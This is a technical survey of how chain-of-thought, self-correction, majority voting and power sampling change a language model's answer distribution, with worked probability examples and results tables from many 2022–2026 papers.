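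Fixing the statement before the search begins removes this effect. In *LeanMarathon* (2026), a reviewing agent compares the original theorem, a written restatement and the Lean version before other agents start proving anything. It can report a mismatch but not edit the statement. EconCSLib has a language model translate the Lean statement back into ordinary mathematics without seeing the source, so a person can compare the result with the original paper.

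## Chain-of-thought and self-consistency

Best-of-N sampling needs a verifier, but a model's answers can also shift without an outside check. Writing out its reasoning first changes the probabilities a model gives its answers, and the model may abandon some of its attempts along the way. In self-consistency, a program samples several answers to the same question and returns the most common one. Abandoning attempts and voting are forms of selection, while reasoning before answering can have the same effect on the answers without being selection.

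### Averaging over hidden reasoning

In chain-of-thought, the model writes intermediate steps before it answers. Call the question x, the reasoning text (the trace) z, and the answer y. The model draws a trace and then draws an answer that depends on it. For a reader who sees only the answer, the probability of y is a sum over all the traces the model might have written:

p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z), summed over all traces z

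*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) distinguishes this sum from the probability of y when the same model answers without a trace. The two can differ greatly. Suppose a model asked for 17 × 24 answers 408 with probability 0.2 when it has to answer at once. When it reasons first, it writes a sound calculation with probability 0.7 and then answers 408 with probability 0.98. After a flawed calculation, it answers 408 with probability 0.02. The probability of 408 with reasoning is then 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.692.

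The correct answer has become more than three times as probable, although the model discarded no traces and sampled every token at its base probability. The distribution of whole texts is still the base model's, but the reader sees only the last part of each one.

Someone who sees only the answers can't tell this apart from selection. A check that passed right direct answers nine times as often as wrong ones would also raise the probability of 408 from 0.2 to 0.692.

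Selection does begin when someone keeps traces because of the answers they led to. By Bayes' rule, the traces that end in y have the distribution

p(z | x, y) = p(z | x) · p(y | x, z) / p(y | x)

This is the reweighting formula again, with p(y | x, z) as the survival probability of the trace. In the example, sound calculations make up 70 per cent of all traces but 99 per cent of those that end in 408. Someone who reads only the traces that end in correct answers will overrate the model's reasoning. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) draws training examples approximately from this reweighted distribution, using Markov chain Monte Carlo because there is no direct way to sample from it.

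### Drafts that fail a self-check

A single trace can contain several attempts. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* using Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. A model might try a combination, find that the result is too high, and try another. Gandhi and colleagues call checking the result "verification" and abandoning a failed attempt for a new one "backtracking".

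A simple model of this process is a loop that writes independent drafts until one passes a self-check. The check changes the odds of a correct answer in the same way as an imperfect verifier in best-of-N sampling, so it helps only if it is more likely to pass a correct draft than an incorrect one. The table shows the effect on a model whose drafts are correct 60 per cent of the time.

| Right drafts that pass | Wrong drafts that pass | Final answer right | Average number of drafts |
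|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 93% | 1.7 |
| 90% | 60% | 69% | 1.3 |
| 99% | 95% | 61% | 1.0 |
| 80% | 80% | 60% | 1.25 |
| 60% | 80% | 53% | 1.5 |

The last two rows show that rejecting more drafts doesn't by itself improve the answers. A check that rejects drafts at random uses extra tokens without changing the distribution of answers, and one that rejects mostly correct drafts makes the answers worse.

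Real traces differ from this loop because an abandoned draft stays in the text. The next draft depends on it, so the model may avoid the earlier error or repeat it. A reader of the full trace can also count the failures, which isn't possible from the accepted outputs alone.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, analysed a close relative of the loop. A program asks a model the same question again and again, and shows it only its latest answer. Let K be the chance that a right answer stays right and F the chance that a wrong one becomes right. If the accuracy before a round is A, the accuracy after it is A·K + (1 − A)·F. Repeated rounds approach

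F / (1 − K + F)

This limit doesn't depend on the accuracy of the first answer. If K is 1, the model never gives up a right answer, so accuracy approaches 100 per cent as long as F is above zero. Yang and colleagues tested eight models on eight datasets and found that the curve they predicted from a single round closely matched the results over five rounds.

The formula also suggests that rechecking a draft that has already passed can improve accuracy. If the model applies the check in the second row of the table in every round and replaces each failed answer with a fresh draft, a right answer stays right with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96, and a wrong one becomes right with probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Accuracy approaches 0.24/(0.24 + 0.04), or 86 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for stopping at the first pass, because a wrong draft that passes once can still fail later. This assumes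 that each verdict is independent of the last. A model that misses an error once will probably miss it again, so the real gain should be smaller.

The rates can also change from round to round. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models judged their own answers correctly 70 to 87 per cent of the time, but became worse at recognising the right answers still in the loop. Selection probably explains part of this, since the right answers that a model easily recognises leave the loop early. The loop still corrected more answers than it made wrong.

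### How often reflection changes the answer

Reasoning models are language models trained to write long traces before they answer. They often keep writing well after they first reach an answer, with phrases such as "wait" and "let me check". Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured what this later text achieves. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems, and used another language model to mark every line that contained a candidate answer. They counted everything after the first candidate as reflection.

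More than 90 per cent of the reflections ended in the same answer as before, whether that answer was right or wrong. For most models, fewer than 2 per cent turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection used between 17 and 48 per cent of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. These results resemble the third row of the table, where the check passes nearly everything.

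The 2 per cent figure understates how much reflection helps, because most first answers are right and need no correction. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer, its accuracy fell from 84.7 to 80.9 per cent. Reflection had therefore removed about a fifth of the errors, although some of the drop may come from stopping a trace before it had really reached an answer.

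Models trained on more reflection score higher, but mainly because their first answers improve. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on traces cut off at either the first or the sixth candidate answer. Training on the longer traces raised accuracy by about 4 points, with 3.75 from better first answers and 0.3 from later corrections. Adding more examples of successful correction to the training data didn't make the models better at correcting themselves.

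Gandhi and colleagues' results seem to point the other way. They trained two small models on Countdown with the same reinforcement learning, and Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60 per cent accuracy while Llama-3.2-3B reached 30 per cent. Qwen already verified and backtracked before training, whereas Llama rarely did. After preliminary training on examples of backtracking, Llama matched Qwen, even when every example ended in a wrong solution. With preliminary training on placeholder text of the same length, Llama reached only 30 to 35 per cent, so extra length alone did not cause the improvement.

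The two findings are compatible, because drafts are easier to check in Countdown than in competition mathematics. A Countdown combination either reaches the target or misses it, so wrong drafts almost never pass. A model that abandons them is still searching for its first answer, and Kang and colleagues would not count that as reflection. In mathematics, the model has to find a flaw in its own argument, often with the same knowledge that produced the flaw. Checks on intermediate results seem to have this weakness too. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) used GPT-5 to classify the rechecks in reasoning traces and found that the rechecks seldom corrected an error.

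Reflection has more errors to correct when a model's first answer is often wrong. *AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven recent models on 400 rebus puzzles, which encode a word or phrase in a picture, and compared the first answer in each visible trace with the last. The table shows results for five of the models, in per cent.

| Model | First answer right | Wrong first answers corrected | Right first answers lost | Final answer right |
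|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.5 | 11.9 | 0.0 | 15.9 |
| MiniMax M3 | 10.5 | 3.9 | 11.1 | 12.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 50.0 | 22.8 | 5.9 | 58.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 52.5 | 11.8 | 5.3 | 55.3 |
| Doubao 2.1 Pro | 85.6 | 15.8 | 1.8 | 86.4 |

All eleven models improved, by between 0.6 and 11.4 points. The gain depends on the starting point as well as on the quality of the checking. MiniMax M3 lost a larger share of its right answers than it corrected of its wrong ones, and still gained, because nine in ten of its first answers were wrong. Doubao 2.1 Pro corrected a larger share of its errors than Kimi K3 did but had few to correct. (These figures cover only traces with both a first and a final answer. Over all 400 puzzles, Doubao solved 41.2 per cent.)

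Guo and colleagues also found that models often reached a better interpretation of a puzzle and then dropped it. The share of better interpretations dropped ranged from 8 to 60 per cent, depending on the model. In the loop described above, this corresponds to a check that rejects correct drafts.

Models that change strategy partway through a solution often get the answer wrong. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examined more than a million reasoning traces, mostly from small models, and found a clear change of strategy in only 6.3 per cent. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B was right in 28 per cent of the traces with such a change and 66 per cent of the others. Models may change strategy more often on problems they are already failing, so this gap doesn't show that the change does harm. For a smaller Qwen model, the gap fell from 18 percentage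 points to 8 once the analysis controlled for the problem. The remaining 8 points may reflect attempts that had gone wrong before the model changed strategy.

Prompting the same smaller model to reconsider had a clearer benefit. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro asked it each question again with an added instruction to rethink, and accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 32.2 to 40.6 per cent. The instruction made a difference, because a plain second attempt would have left average accuracy unchanged. The model corrected 23 per cent of its wrong answers but also changed the same share of its right answers to wrong ones. Accuracy still rose because twice as many answers were wrong as right on the first attempt. If these rates held over further rounds, accuracy would level off at about 51 per cent, according to Yang and colleagues' formula.

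### Whether the written reasoning decides the answer

A trace affects the answer only if p(y | x, z) varies with z. If this probability is the same for every trace, the sum over traces equals that probability. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) similarly defines faithful reasoning as information passing from the question to the answer only through the trace.

A process verifier changes which reasoning traces are kept by rejecting those that look bad. If the answer doesn't depend on the trace, the distribution of answers stays the same however strict the verifier is.

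Researchers test for this dependence by altering or removing the trace. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes the standard methods, which include asking for the answer without the reasoning, inserting an error, paraphrasing the text, and replacing it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same despite an inserted error or filler, it probably didn't depend on the reasoning. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), the trace's influence on the answer varied substantially by task in early tests of this kind on Claude models.

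Another test adds a hint to the question that points to a particular answer. Models often follow the hint, but *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning mention it less than 20 per cent of the time. This failing differs from the one that inserted errors reveal, because the written reasoning can determine the answer and still be a poor explanation of it, if it leaves out a hint that influenced the reasoning.

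In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a small network that reads a model's internal activations, to predict the model's final answer partway through a reasoning trace. They compared it with a second language model that read only the text so far. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions that mostly require recall, the probe could often predict DeepSeek-R1's answer long before the text revealed it. In one history question, the probe was more than 90 per cent confident from the start, yet the trace went through all four options three times. On the harder GPQA questions, the probe and the second model improved together as the trace went on, which suggests that DeepSeek-R1 was still working out the answer.

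The same contrast was weaker in a second model, GPT-OSS 120B, whose internal state was ahead of its text on GPQA as well. A trace is therefore more likely to matter on a harder problem, but isn't certain to. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports a similar pattern in earlier research, where reasoning tended to be faithful if the model needed it to perform well.

The effect of model size on faithfulness is less settled. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, early tests found less faithful reasoning in larger models, but according to *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, what appear to be the same tests found the opposite. Boppana and colleagues' measurements support the first account. Within the DeepSeek-R1 family, the probe could generally predict larger models' answers earlier than smaller models' answers to the same questions, presumably because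 the larger models already knew more of the answers.

Backtracking in the text, such as a "wait", is modest evidence that the model was unsure during the response, but not that its answer was changing at that point. Boppana and colleagues found reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracks in 2.0 per cent of the steps when the probe was confident throughout, and in 4.5 per cent otherwise. They found no consistent link in time between these moments and shifts in the probe's prediction.

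### Agreement between samples

Self-consistency draws several traces for each question and returns the most common final answer, without judging the reasoning. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) drew 40 traces per question. With Google's PaLM-540B, this raised accuracy on GSM8K to 74.4 per cent, from 56.5 per cent for a single trace made by choosing the most probable token at each step.

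The vote estimates which answer has the largest total probability over all traces, which can differ from the answer of the most probable trace. If one trace has probability 0.1 and ends in a wrong answer, while twenty others have probability 0.03 each and end in the right one, the right answer has a total probability of 0.6.

Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability of its trace, and accuracy on GSM8K dropped to 59.9 per cent. Sampling already draws probable traces more often, so this weighting counts their probability twice. A few traces can also dominate the vote, because the probabilities of long texts differ enormously. Adjusting the weights for length brought accuracy back to 74.1 per cent.

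The exact effect of a vote on the answer's distribution has no simple formula, but a close relative does. Suppose a program draws k independent answers and accepts only if they all agree. Otherwise it discards them and draws k more. The chance that all k are the answer a is p(a)ᵏ, so the accepted answer has probability

p(a)ᵏ / Σ p(b)ᵏ, summed over all answers b

If the first of the k answers is a, it passes when the other k − 1 match it, so its survival probability is p(a)ᵏ⁻¹. Multiplying this by p(a) gives the numerator, p(a)ᵏ. The power applies to the total probability of an answer, rather than to the probability of a whole text as in power sampling, so traces that lead to the same answer keep their relative probabilities.

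| Answer | One sample | Two agree | Four agree | Most common of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.13 |

In the last column, the program breaks ties at random. Voting sharpens the distribution less than requiring a similar number of samples to agree unanimously, but it always produces an answer. In this example, four samples all agree only 7 per cent of the time, so a program that requires unanimity draws about 55 samples on average before it accepts an answer.

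A reader who sees many answers to the same question accepted in this way can recover the original probabilities by taking the k-th root of each answer's frequency and rescaling. This turns 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11 back into 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The method works because the chance of acceptance depends only on the probabilities. It is impossible with an ordinary check, because the acceptance rate can't be inferred from the accepted texts. The reader also has to know k, and a majority vote over many samples returns the same answer almost every time, which leaves too little variation to recover the probabilities.

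### When the most common answer is wrong

The formula does not depend on which answer is correct. If A is wrong and B is right, a single sample is right 30 per cent of the time, but when four samples agree, they are right only 11 per cent of the time. A vote among 40 samples would be right about 7 per cent of the time. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that if a wrong answer is more probable than the right one, the chance of a right answer goes to zero as the number of votes grows.

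A vote therefore helps on some questions and hurts on others. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), two small models answered the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA benchmark. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6 per cent of the questions for one model and 65.7 per cent for the other. These percentages overstate the damage to average accuracy, because voting can lower accuracy by at most 10 points on a question the model gets right 10 per cent of the time, but can raise it by 40 points on one it gets right 60 per cent of the time. Choosing the best number of votes for each question would have raised accuracy by 14 to 17 points over a single sample, but neither the level of agreement among samples nor the model's uncertainty showed which questions should not be put to a vote.

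Agreement among sampled answers is good evidence that an answer is correct only if wrong answers tend to differ from each other. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often two wrong answers to the same question match. Qwen3 models can answer with or without a reasoning trace, so Althoubi could compare the two modes using the same weights. Reasoning made wrong answers match more often in all ten comparisons, across five benchmarks and two model sizes. On MATH-500, the rate for the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 38 to 51 per cent.

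We can put this rate, C, into the agreement formula. If a model answers a question correctly with probability a, two agreeing samples are right with probability

a² / (a² + (1 − a)²·C)

For a question that the model gets right half the time, raising C from 0.38 to 0.51 lowers this from 72 to 66 per cent. But reasoning also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right, from 37 to 14 per cent on average. The two effects roughly cancelled on MATH-500, where voting among eight samples recovered about a quarter of the possible improvement for both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

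Weighting the votes by the model's confidence didn't help. Althoubi tried seven weighting methods on eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain vote. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5 per cent of the time.

Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, asked how many wrong votes could be corrected. They gave three reasoning models 150 competition problems and took a vote among 16 answers to each. The vote was right 78.4 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the 16 answers included the right one only 43 per cent of the time, so even a perfect verifier choosing from the same sample could not have corrected most of the wrong votes.

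They then drew eight more answers and replaced the original result if at least k of the eight agreed on a different one. These extra samples from the same model seldom changed the result, and never did when k was 7 or 8. The agreement formula predicts this, because the new samples come from the same distribution and tend to give the same answer.

Having the model write programs and running them worked better. With k = 6, this corrected 2.6 answers per 100 and made no correct answers wrong. The model's answers have a different distribution when it writes programs, so it need not make errors on the same questions. Using a stronger model for the eight extra answers also improved the weakest model's results. But at every value of k, a plain vote among the stronger model's eight answers was more accurate than combining them with the weaker model's 16 votes.

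## Power sampling, where the model's own likelihood is the judge

Power sampling shifts probability towards whole texts that are already likely under the base model, much as a vote among samples favours the answers a model gives most often. It needs no verifier, answer key or further training, because it scores each text only by the base model's own probability for it.

The power distribution is the base model's probability of each whole text, raised to a power α above 1 and renormalised:

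π(x) = p(x)ᵅ / Σ p(y)ᵅ, summed over all texts y

Most experiments use α = 4. A text that is twice as probable as another under the base model then becomes 16 times as probable. If α is a whole number, a program could produce this distribution by drawing α texts at a time and accepting them only when they are all identical. This is the agreement rule from the previous section, applied to texts instead of answers. But texts of several hundred tokens almost never repeat, so the program would need to draw impractically many of them.

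Power sampling is a form of selection, equivalent to accepting each draft x with probability p(x)ᵅ⁻¹. This makes improbable texts rarer but still possible.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed using the power distribution to get better reasoning from a base model without further training. They built on research suggesting that reinforcement learning mostly concentrates probability on texts the model could already produce.

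### The difference from a low temperature

Most language-model software already has a setting that sharpens probabilities, called the temperature. At a temperature of 1/α, a sampler raises each next-token probability to the power α and renormalises before drawing the token:

p(v | s)ᵅ / Z(s), where Z(s) = Σ p(w | s)ᵅ, summed over all tokens w

Karan and Du prove that sampling at a low temperature doesn't produce the power distribution. A token's base probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that could follow from it. A low temperature raises this sum to the power α, whereas the power distribution raises each text's probability to the power α and then adds up the results. The power distribution therefore favors a token that leads to one probable text over an equally probable token whose probability is divided among many texts.

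Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, derive the exact relation. Under the power distribution, the probability of the next token v is proportional to

p(v | s)ᵅ · ζ(sv)

where ζ(s) is the sum of p(continuation | s)ᵅ over all continuations of s. Equivalently, ζ(s) is the average of p(continuation | s)ᵅ⁻¹ over the continuations that the base model writes. It plays the part of the survival probability h, with an expected score in place of the chance of passing a check.

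Sampling at a low temperature leaves ζ out, which is correct only for the last token, because nothing follows it. At earlier positions, ζ can differ greatly between candidate tokens. For example, if α is 4, ζ is 1 for a token with only one possible continuation and 10 × 0.1⁴, or 0.001, for a token with ten equally probable ones.

### Planning and guessing

Ji and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model that has to answer 2 + 2. It first writes either PLAN, with probability 0.4, or GUESS, with probability 0.6. After PLAN, it always writes a calculation, then answers 4 with probability 0.95 or 5 with probability 0.05. After GUESS, it answers 4 with probability 0.55 or 5 with probability 0.45.

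Only four texts are possible. Their base probabilities are 0.38 for planning and answering 4, 0.02 for planning and answering 5, 0.33 for guessing 4 and 0.27 for guessing 5. The table compares four ways of sampling them, with α = 4.

| Distribution | Starts with PLAN | Answers 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Low temperature | 0.165 | 0.74 |
| Power distribution | 0.55 | 0.86 |
| Conditioned on the right answer | 0.535 | 1.00 |

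At a low temperature, the first choice depends only on the weights 0.4⁴ for PLAN and 0.6⁴ for GUESS, so the probability of PLAN falls to 0.165. The power distribution also multiplies these weights by ζ, which is 0.95⁴ + 0.05⁴ = 0.81 after PLAN and 0.55⁴ + 0.45⁴ = 0.13 after GUESS. This raises the probability of PLAN to 0.55.

Conditioning on the right answer gives PLAN a probability of 0.38/0.71 = 0.535, almost the same as under the power distribution. The match is a coincidence of the exponent, because at α = 8 the power distribution would raise PLAN's probability to 0.72. Conditioning also removes all wrong answers, whereas the power distribution still gives 14 per cent of its probability to guessing 5.

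The power distribution does not depend on which answer is right. Suppose the toy model had the two answers swapped, so that it usually planned its way to 5, the wrong answer. Each text would have a counterpart in the original model with the same probability, so the power distribution would sharpen the probabilities in the same way. The chance of the right answer would fall from 29 per cent to 14 per cent.

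### Rewriting a text step by step

Karan and Du sample from the power distribution with Markov chain Monte Carlo, the approach that Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues used to correct masked text. Their program writes a block of 192 tokens at a low temperature. It then picks a random position in the text so far, rewrites everything after it, and decides whether to keep the new ending. It does this ten times before adding the next block.

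The decision has the same form as it did for masking. A low temperature divides by Z(s) at every step, so it inflates a text's probability by a factor of 1/Z for each prefix, just as masking inflates it by one over the allowed mass. The program therefore accepts a new ending with probability

min(1, product of Z along the new ending / product of Z along the old ending)

Z is close to 1 where the model is nearly certain of the next token and small where it is not, so the rule favours endings in which the model is rarely unsure. In the toy example, the program always accepts a change from GUESS to PLAN but accepts the reverse about one time in six.

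This rewriting takes time. Karan and Du calculate that, for answers of average length on the MATH500 benchmark, the program generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. It also has to finish each rewrite before starting the next.

### Estimating the continuations directly

Ji and colleagues avoid the rewriting by estimating ζ with trial continuations. In the basic version, the program takes the eight most probable next tokens and generates eight trial continuations from each. It raises the probability of each trial to the power α − 1 and averages the results for each token to estimate ζ. It then draws one of the eight tokens with probability proportional to p(v | s)ᵅ times the estimate.

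Doing this for every token would be very slow, so the experiments work with blocks of 192 tokens. The program draws several candidate blocks from the base model, keeps the eight most probable, and tests each with eight trial continuations of another 192 tokens. It then chooses a block and repeats from there. In the terms used for grammars, the lookahead horizon is 192 tokens beyond the block.

With so few trials, the estimates are noisy. At α = 4, a trial whose log-probability is 2 higher than another's counts about 400 times as much, so one trial can dominate the average. The choice of block also depends on each candidate's estimate divided by the total for all eight, and a ratio of noisy estimates is biased even when the individual estimates are unbiased.

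To reduce this bias, Ji and colleagues use the jackknife, a statistical technique. The program calculates the probabilities once with all eight trials and then eight more times, leaving out a different trial each time. The corrected value is eight times the full estimate minus seven times the average of the eight leave-one-out estimates. With M trials, the bias then shrinks in proportion to 1/M² instead of 1/M. Without the correction, accuracy was 4.3 percentage points lower on average across three models and three benchmarks.

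The block version has another bias that the jackknife doesn't remove. Candidates are sampled from the base model, so probable blocks already appear more often among them. The right weight for a block is therefore its probability to the power α − 1, times ζ. The program uses the power α instead, which counts the block's probability one extra time. With many candidates, the output distribution would be sharper than intended.

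Looking further ahead made little difference. On MATH500, accuracy with Qwen2.5-Math-7B was 74.8 per cent with trials of 48 tokens, 75.8 with 192 and 74.8 with 768, and differences this small could easily be chance on 500 problems. Block size mattered more, with accuracy falling to 70.4 per cent for blocks of 768 tokens, which give the program few chances to switch to a different continuation.

### Results on mathematics and code

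The table shows Ji and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-7B as the percentage of problems solved with a single final answer. "Most probable of 32" is best-of-N sampling with the base model's likelihood as the score. The last row shows results for a version of the model trained on mathematics problems with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method.

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
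| Ordinary sampling | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 |
| Most probable of 32 | 65.0 | 60.9 | 28.2 |
| Vote among 16 | 67.0 | 74.2 | 28.2 |
| Power sampling, Karan and Du's method | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 |
| Power sampling, Ji and colleagues' method | 70.8 | 75.6 | 34.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 |

On MATH500, power sampling gained 21 points over ordinary sampling and came within about 3 points of reinforcement learning. A low temperature alone, which adds almost no computation, accounted for 13 of the 21 points. On HumanEval, power sampling scored 75.6 per cent, compared with 56.1 for the model trained with reinforcement learning, but that model had trained only on mathematics.

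Voting among ordinary samples sometimes worked better than power sampling. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vote among 16 samples solved 78.9 per cent of MATH500, compared with 75.8 per cent for Ji and colleagues' method and 78.5 per cent for reinforcement learning. But voting requires answers that a program can compare, while power sampling can also produce prose.

Ji and colleagues' method was 2.5 to 11 times faster than Karan and Du's. In the slowest case, it cut the average time per problem from 2.5 minutes to 0.22 minutes. It is still about 2.5 to 3.5 times slower than ordinary sampling, and the increase in computation is larger than that. Generating eight candidate blocks and 64 trials of the same length requires at least 72 tokens for each one kept, unless the trials end early. The method is fast despite this because a graphics processor can run the trials in parallel.

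Power sampling also kept more variety than reinforcement learning. Ji and colleagues drew eight answers to each of 100 MATH500 problems with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The rate of duplicate answers was 58.3 per cent at a low temperature, 62.5 per cent with their power sampling method and 83.3 per cent after reinforcement learning. Karan and Du found that extra attempts kept helping under power sampling, whereas the model trained with reinforcement learning soon stopped solving new problems.

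### Parallel candidates and better places to cut

*Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) uses sequential Monte Carlo instead. It writes 64 candidate texts in parallel at a temperature of 1/α and resamples them when their weights become too unequal. The paper proves that this temperature is the best choice for a program that doesn't look ahead, because a candidate's new weight is then Z(s) whichever token the program draws. The remaining differences in weight come from how uncertain the model is along each text.

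Those differences can eliminate good candidates before they reach the part where the model becomes more certain. The program therefore raises the exponent gradually from 1 to 4 over the first 100 tokens. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, this increased accuracy from 74.0 to 76.2 per cent. On Qwen2.5-7B, the method took 1.61 times as long as ordinary sampling, compared with 28 times for Karan and Du's method on the same hardware.

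Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling* (a different paper from Karan and Du's), keep the rewriting method but change where it cuts the text. A random cut usually falls in the middle of a calculation, so the new ending repeats the old approach in slightly different words. Their program cuts more often where the model's uncertainty about the next token jumps, which tends to happen when the model is choosing a method. In a test on MATH500, they rewrote texts 16 times from each of several positions. The share of different final answers was 0.63 after large jumps and 0.47 after small ones.

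Zhou and colleagues also wrote their own versions of the other samplers, which makes it possible to compare results for Qwen2.5-7B across research groups.

| Method | Tested by | MATH500, low temperature | MATH500, power sampling | HumanEval, low temperature | HumanEval, power sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial continuations | Ji and colleagues | 62.8 | 70.8 | 52.4 | 75.6 |
| Trial continuations | Zhou and colleagues | 62.3 | 70.4 | 64.3 | 66.2 |
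| Parallel candidates | Azizi and colleagues | 62.8 | 71.5 | 72.0 | 78.1 |
| Parallel candidates | Zhou and colleagues | 62.3 | 69.8 | 64.3 | 64.9 |
| Cuts at uncertain points | Zhou and colleagues | 62.3 | 71.9 | 64.3 | 68.9 |

Power sampling scored 7 to 10 points above low-temperature sampling in every mathematics comparison, but the programming results vary much more between studies. The same method scored 23 points above low-temperature sampling in Ji and colleagues' tests and 2 points above it in Zhou and colleagues'. Ordinary sampling from the same model also varied, scoring 32.9 per cent on HumanEval in one study and 64.0 per cent in another. The groups probably prompted the model or extracted its code differently, so the large gains on HumanEval are weak evidence for power sampling itself.

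None of these studies measures how close its samples come to the true power distribution on a real task, but one result is indirect evidence of a gap. Cutting at random points and cutting at uncertain points have the same target distribution, yet with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, cutting at uncertain points produced texts of higher likelihood. At least one of the two methods must therefore have stopped before reaching the target.

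### When the most probable text is wrong

Power sampling helps only if correct texts tend to be more probable than wrong ones. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, give the exact condition for a single question. Let P be the chance of a correct text at the current exponent. As α increases, P changes at the rate

P · (1 − P) · (average log-probability of correct texts − average log-probability of wrong texts)

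where both averages are over the current power distribution. For the toy model at α = 1, the difference in brackets is 0.46, so P rises by about 0.09 per unit of α. With the answers the wrong way round, it falls at the same rate.

The sign of the difference can change as α grows. When α is very high, nearly every sample is the single most probable text, so nearly all samples are right or nearly all are wrong. If that text is wrong, accuracy may rise at first and then fall to nearly zero as α increases.

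Xiao and colleagues tested exponents of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 on 20 MATH500 questions. One question reached its highest accuracy only at an exponent of 16, while another was already at 100 per cent with an exponent of 2. Average accuracy was 17 points lower with an exponent of 4 for every question than with the best exponent for each, and 13 points lower with an exponent of 2. Some of this gap is due to chance, because the highest of five noisy measurements tends to overestimate the true accuracy.

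Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found that power sampling can reduce accuracy when answers are chosen by vote, a failure that single-answer tests miss. With votes among eight samples, replacing ordinary samples with power samples at α = 4 lowered accuracy in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 18.5 points. In the setting they examined most closely, power sampling raised the total probability of correct texts, but raised the probability of the strongest wrong answer by even more.

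For example, suppose three texts with probability 0.10 each lead to the right answer and one text with probability 0.15 leads to a wrong one. The remaining 0.55 is spread over thousands of rare texts with scattered answers. In a vote among many ordinary samples, the right answer wins by 30 per cent to 15. With α = 4, the rare texts have almost no weight, while the right answer has a weight of 3 × 0.10⁴ and the wrong one 0.15⁴. The right answer's share rises to 37 per cent, but the wrong answer's share rises to 63 per cent, so the wrong answer wins the vote.

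In the same example, power sampling raises the chance that at least one of several samples is right, because this chance depends only on the total probability of correct texts. Good results with repeated attempts therefore don't show that a sampler has kept a useful variety of solutions.

An early sign of this problem was that Wang and colleagues' probability-weighted vote did worse than a plain vote. The weighted vote estimates the result of a vote under the power distribution with α = 2.

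Yang and colleagues also point out that a fixed exponent affects some questions far more than others. At α = 4, a difference of 1 in log-probability between two texts multiplies their relative probability by 20, and a difference of 5 multiplies it by about 3 million. They instead replace a text's probability with its rank among the texts for the same question. The weight rises with rank but levels off near the top, so no single text can dominate. They report that votes with these weights reversed the losses and were more accurate than standard multi-sample methods.

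Xiao and colleagues instead choose a separate exponent for each question. Their program can't check which answers are correct, so it uses agreement among the samples as a substitute. If the answers that agree with each other tend to have higher likelihood, it raises the exponent. Otherwise, it lowers it. This method outperformed fixed exponents on MATH500, HumanEval and GPQA. But when most samples share the same wrong answer, the program can move the exponent in the wrong direction.

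A reader who knows a text came from power sampling can't treat its high likelihood as evidence that it is correct, because the sampler selected it for high likelihood. With many samples of a short text, the reader could still recover the base model's relative probabilities by taking roots of the sample frequencies, as with unanimous agreement. This doesn't work for final answers that follow a reasoning trace, because each trace's probability is raised to a power before the probabilities of traces with the same answer are added. In the toy example, taking fourth roots of 0.86 and 0.14 would give 0.61 as the base model's probability of answering 4, but the true figure is 0.71.

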